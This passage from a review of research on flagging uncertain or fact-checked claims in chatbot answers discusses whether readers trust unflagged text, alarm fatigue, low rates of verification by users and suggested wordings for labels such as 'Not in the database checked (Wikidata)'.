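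If a checker flags two sentences in an answer, a reader may assume that it has confirmed the rest. *SpanUQ* (2026) warns of this risk for a system that highlights passages where a model is uncertain. The problem is worst for errors the model makes consistently, because the system doesn't highlight them. The warning is an inference, and the paper reports no test of it with readers.

Two studies bear indirectly on whether readers assume that unflagged text has been checked. One person whom Warren and colleagues interviewed took high confidence to mean "you double-checked, you verified", and saw no need to check again. In the experiment by Irons and colleagues, the participants who accepted 60% of wrong answers had read that another AI would check the answers. But both cases involve a positive signal, which unflagged text lacks. A direct test would put the same false sentence in two versions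 of an answer, one with flags on other sentences and one with no flags, and compare how many readers believe it.

Until someone runs that test, designers should assume the risk exists, because so much text would be affected. About two thirds of the claims in ClaimVer's data remained undecided when checked against Wikidata. If a system marked only contradictions, most of its unmarked claims would be ones it could not check.

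One remedy is to mark every part of an answer. In *Facilitating Human-LLM Collaboration through Factuality Scores and Source Attributions* (2024), participants rated several designs, including one that colours every part from red to green and one that highlights only parts scoring below 0.5. Because these were ratings, the study can't show which design would help people catch errors.

### Do false alarms teach readers to ignore flags?

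The idea of alarm fatigue comes from settings such as hospital wards, where staff who hear many false alarms may stop responding to them. Applying the idea to chatbot flags is an analogy, and none of the experiments described here followed readers through weeks of mostly false flags.

The earlier coverage example does make it plausible. The faultless checker contradicted 33 claims and returned *not found* for 667. If both verdicts had the same flag, readers would see 700 flags, and only one in seven would mark an error. It would be sensible for readers to learn to ignore the flags, but they would then miss the 33 contradictions, all of which were real errors.

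The two verdicts therefore need different marks, but FLEEK labels both "questionable". The interface described in *The Performance--Perception Gap in Hallucination-Risk Visualization* (2026) makes a similar distinction, using different colours for intrinsic and extrinsic hallucinations.

The little evidence on repeated exposure is mildly reassuring. In the experiment by Ding and colleagues, people checked citations about as often at the end of the ten questions as at the beginning, and finding a random citation didn't significantly lower their trust in later answers. But the experiment was short, and it tested random citations rather than false alarms.

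People may forgive an occasional false alarm more easily than a false assurance. People interviewed by Warren and colleagues said that a low-confidence label on a right answer would be confusing but acceptable, while a high-confidence label on a wrong one would seriously damage their trust. They were imagining these situations, so they could react differently in daily use. False alarms can do harm even if nobody gets tired of them, as in the highlighting study, where people rejected more correct answers.

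### Do readers act on a prompt to verify?

Much more direct evidence here shows that most people don't check most answers. Ding and colleagues counted moving the mouse over a citation as a check. This takes almost no effort, but people did it for only 9.8% of the answers with citations. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, participants clicked a source for about 26% of the answers that had sources, and 189 of the 308 never clicked one.

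People report checking more than this. In Warren and colleagues' 2025 survey of 1,000 American AI users, about 95% said they verified answers at least some of the time, which even someone who checks one answer in twenty could truthfully say. Being observed may also make people more careful. When Kim and colleagues had 16 people think aloud during a session, the rate of clicking on sources was 64%.

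Checking sources seems to help, but when Theta was wrong, most participants who clicked a source still gave the wrong answer. They were right 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had sources but didn't click. Participants chose whether to click, so some of the difference may reflect how careful they were.

In everyday use, written prompts to verify an answer are modestly associated with checking. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, examined what users wrote after 489,283 chatbot answers. When an answer suggested verifying something, users were 1.23 times as likely to ask for evidence, relative to accepting the answer. For example, if 10 users normally asked for evidence per 80 who accepted the answer, about 12 per 80 would ask after such a suggestion. Users were also 1.24 times as likely to dispute the answer.

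These figures don't show that the prompts caused the difference, since chatbots may include such prompts more often in answers that people would question anyway. The figures also leave out any checking users did outside the chat.

Generic warnings look weaker still. *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* (Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu, 2026) reports a randomised trial in which one such warning failed. Generic warnings have the same problem as the blanket caveat discussed earlier.

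Experience with errors doesn't necessarily make people more cautious either. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) reports a survey of 192 people, most of them in Germany and Switzerland. In it, 49% said hallucinations had not changed their trust, while 31% reported a significant loss. Some said they trusted answers less when the stakes were higher, which is sensible when time for checking is limited. A chatbot could support this by reserving its strongest prompts to verify for claims such as drug doses.

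### Wording and placing a flag

These results suggest several changes to common labels. The suggested wordings are inferences from the experiments, and a developer should test them with readers.

| Instead of | Write | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "Unverified" | "Not in the database checked (Wikidata)" | "Unverified" can sound like a sign of error, although most such claims may be true. |
| "Verified" | "Wikidata gives the same date: 15 April 1771" | Readers may stop checking if they think someone else has done it, and this shows exactly what was confirmed. |
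| "High confidence" | "About 9 in 10 claims like this are right" | People disagree about what "confidence" means. The figure must come from measured results. |
| "This may be wrong" | "The draft said 17 June 1771, but Wikidata gives 15 April 1771" | A visible conflict gives readers something specific to resolve. |
| "Please verify important information" | "Check this dose before using it", with the source text beside it | A generic warning doesn't identify the claim, and most readers don't open links. |

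As before, a claim whose name the program couldn't link to an entry needs a different label, such as "not checked".

Since few people click links, the graph's value should appear next to the claim, where it is easiest to check, with a link for anyone who wants more. The people Warren and colleagues interviewed preferred this kind of design, with excerpts from the source attached to specific claims.

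Flagging every *not found* claim would cover an answer with warnings, some of them false alarms, but leaving those claims unmarked could make them look confirmed. A possible compromise is to put a small link to the evidence on each *supported* claim and a prominent mark on each *contradicted* one, and leave the rest plain. A line above the answer would explain the plain text: "Wikidata had information on 4 of these 12 claims. Unmarked claims have not been confirmed." Readers may skip that line as they do other general disclaimers, so high-stakes claims would still need their own warning.
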